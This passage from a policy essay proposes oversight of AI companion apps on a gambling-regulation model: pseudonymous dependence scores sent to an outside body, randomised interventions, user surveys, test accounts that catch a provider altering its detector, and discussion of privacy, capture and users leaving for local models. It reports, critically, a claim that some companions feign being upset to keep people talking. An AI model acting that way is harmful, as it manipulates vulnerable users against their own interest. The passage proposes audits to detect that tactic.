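2. Each week, the software sends the body one line per user, containing a random code, a score and any action the provider took.
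3. The body randomly assigns flagged codes to different interventions, which the provider must deliver.
4. The provider forwards an invitation to a sample of users. Those who agree answer the body's questions about sleep, work and attempts to cut down.
5. The body runs test accounts to check that the provider hasn't tampered with the software.

In May, Ruth's score would pass the threshold. The body would see only that a code had been flagged for three weeks in a row. It might assign that code to a group whose companions let users say goodbye without pressing them to stay and offer a nightly limit. Three months later it could ask her how she was sleeping, but it would learn her name only if she gave it.

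The body could also use the scores to find dependent users the software had missed. In the earlier example, the low threshold missed 1,000 dependent users, and interviewing 1,000 unflagged users at random would find only about one of them. If 800 of them were among the 47,000 unflagged users with the highest scores, interviewing 1,000 people at random from that group would find about 17.

Test accounts would expose a provider that secretly changed the threshold. If the body ran 200 accounts that behaved like dependent users, the software should flag about 180 of them. At the high threshold, it would flag only about 100, a difference far too large to be due to chance. A language model could play the users, as one did in the audit of goodbyes. The body would have to pay and connect like an ordinary customer, or the provider might recognise the accounts and treat them differently.

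The same accounts could test the companion's behaviour. De Freitas argues that some companions keep people talking by pretending to be upset, which makes users want to look after them. He suggests that audits check whether a feature supports users or makes it harder for them to leave.

A 1.1% levy on this provider's $120 million of annual revenue would raise $1.3 million, which should pay for several thousand interviews and the test accounts.

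The design still leaves some privacy risks. A dependence score is sensitive even without a name, and the provider would know whom the software had flagged. The law would have to forbid the provider from using the scores for marketing or selling them with the company, as Character.AI planned to do with its risk scores. It should also require the provider to delete the scores early. GamProtect can keep matching people for up to 35 years, according to Payment Expert's *Why Britain’s gambling operators share health data between rivals but not fraud* (2026).

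Agreeing on the legal details could take years. The ICO began working on the single customer view in November 2020, first with the regulator and then with the industry. At the end of 2022, it still wanted operators to fix privacy risks before they used real customers' data. GamProtect shares only basic contact details and a flag. Some companion users would object to any software scoring their messages, even if the provider shared very little of the result.

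### Expertise, capture and escape

An outside body would know less than the provider about how the product works. If a new model wrote longer replies, for example, users might send fewer messages, causing the detector to underestimate their use. The provider would therefore have to warn the body about major updates and help it retest the software.

That cooperation could make the body too friendly with the industry, especially if its staff hoped to work there later. The levy would make the body less financially dependent on individual companies, but it would not reduce their lobbyists' influence on the government. In Britain, the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Gambling Harm* (2026) called governments "far too passive" about new forms of gambling advertising and judged the partly self-regulatory system insufficient. If the AI companion body had to publish its error rates and let independent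 researchers check its coded data, outsiders could notice when it became lenient.

Some users would move to apps outside the system, and they might be the ones who most needed help. A 2019 study that Rossow and colleagues cite found that people with gambling problems provided 17% of turnover on legal gambling in Norway but 46% at foreign companies. But *Attitude Towards Deposit Limits and Relationship with Their Account-Based Data* reports that in a survey of 2,352 Norsk Tipping customers, very few gambled elsewhere after reaching their limit. Limits may work well for most people while the heaviest gamblers leave.

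Companions would be harder to contain, because people can run openly available models on their own computers. If Ruth did this, nobody could detect her dependence, although nobody would profit from keeping her in the conversation. The outside body could still estimate how many people had left by asking its previous interviewees whether they now used a companion elsewhere.
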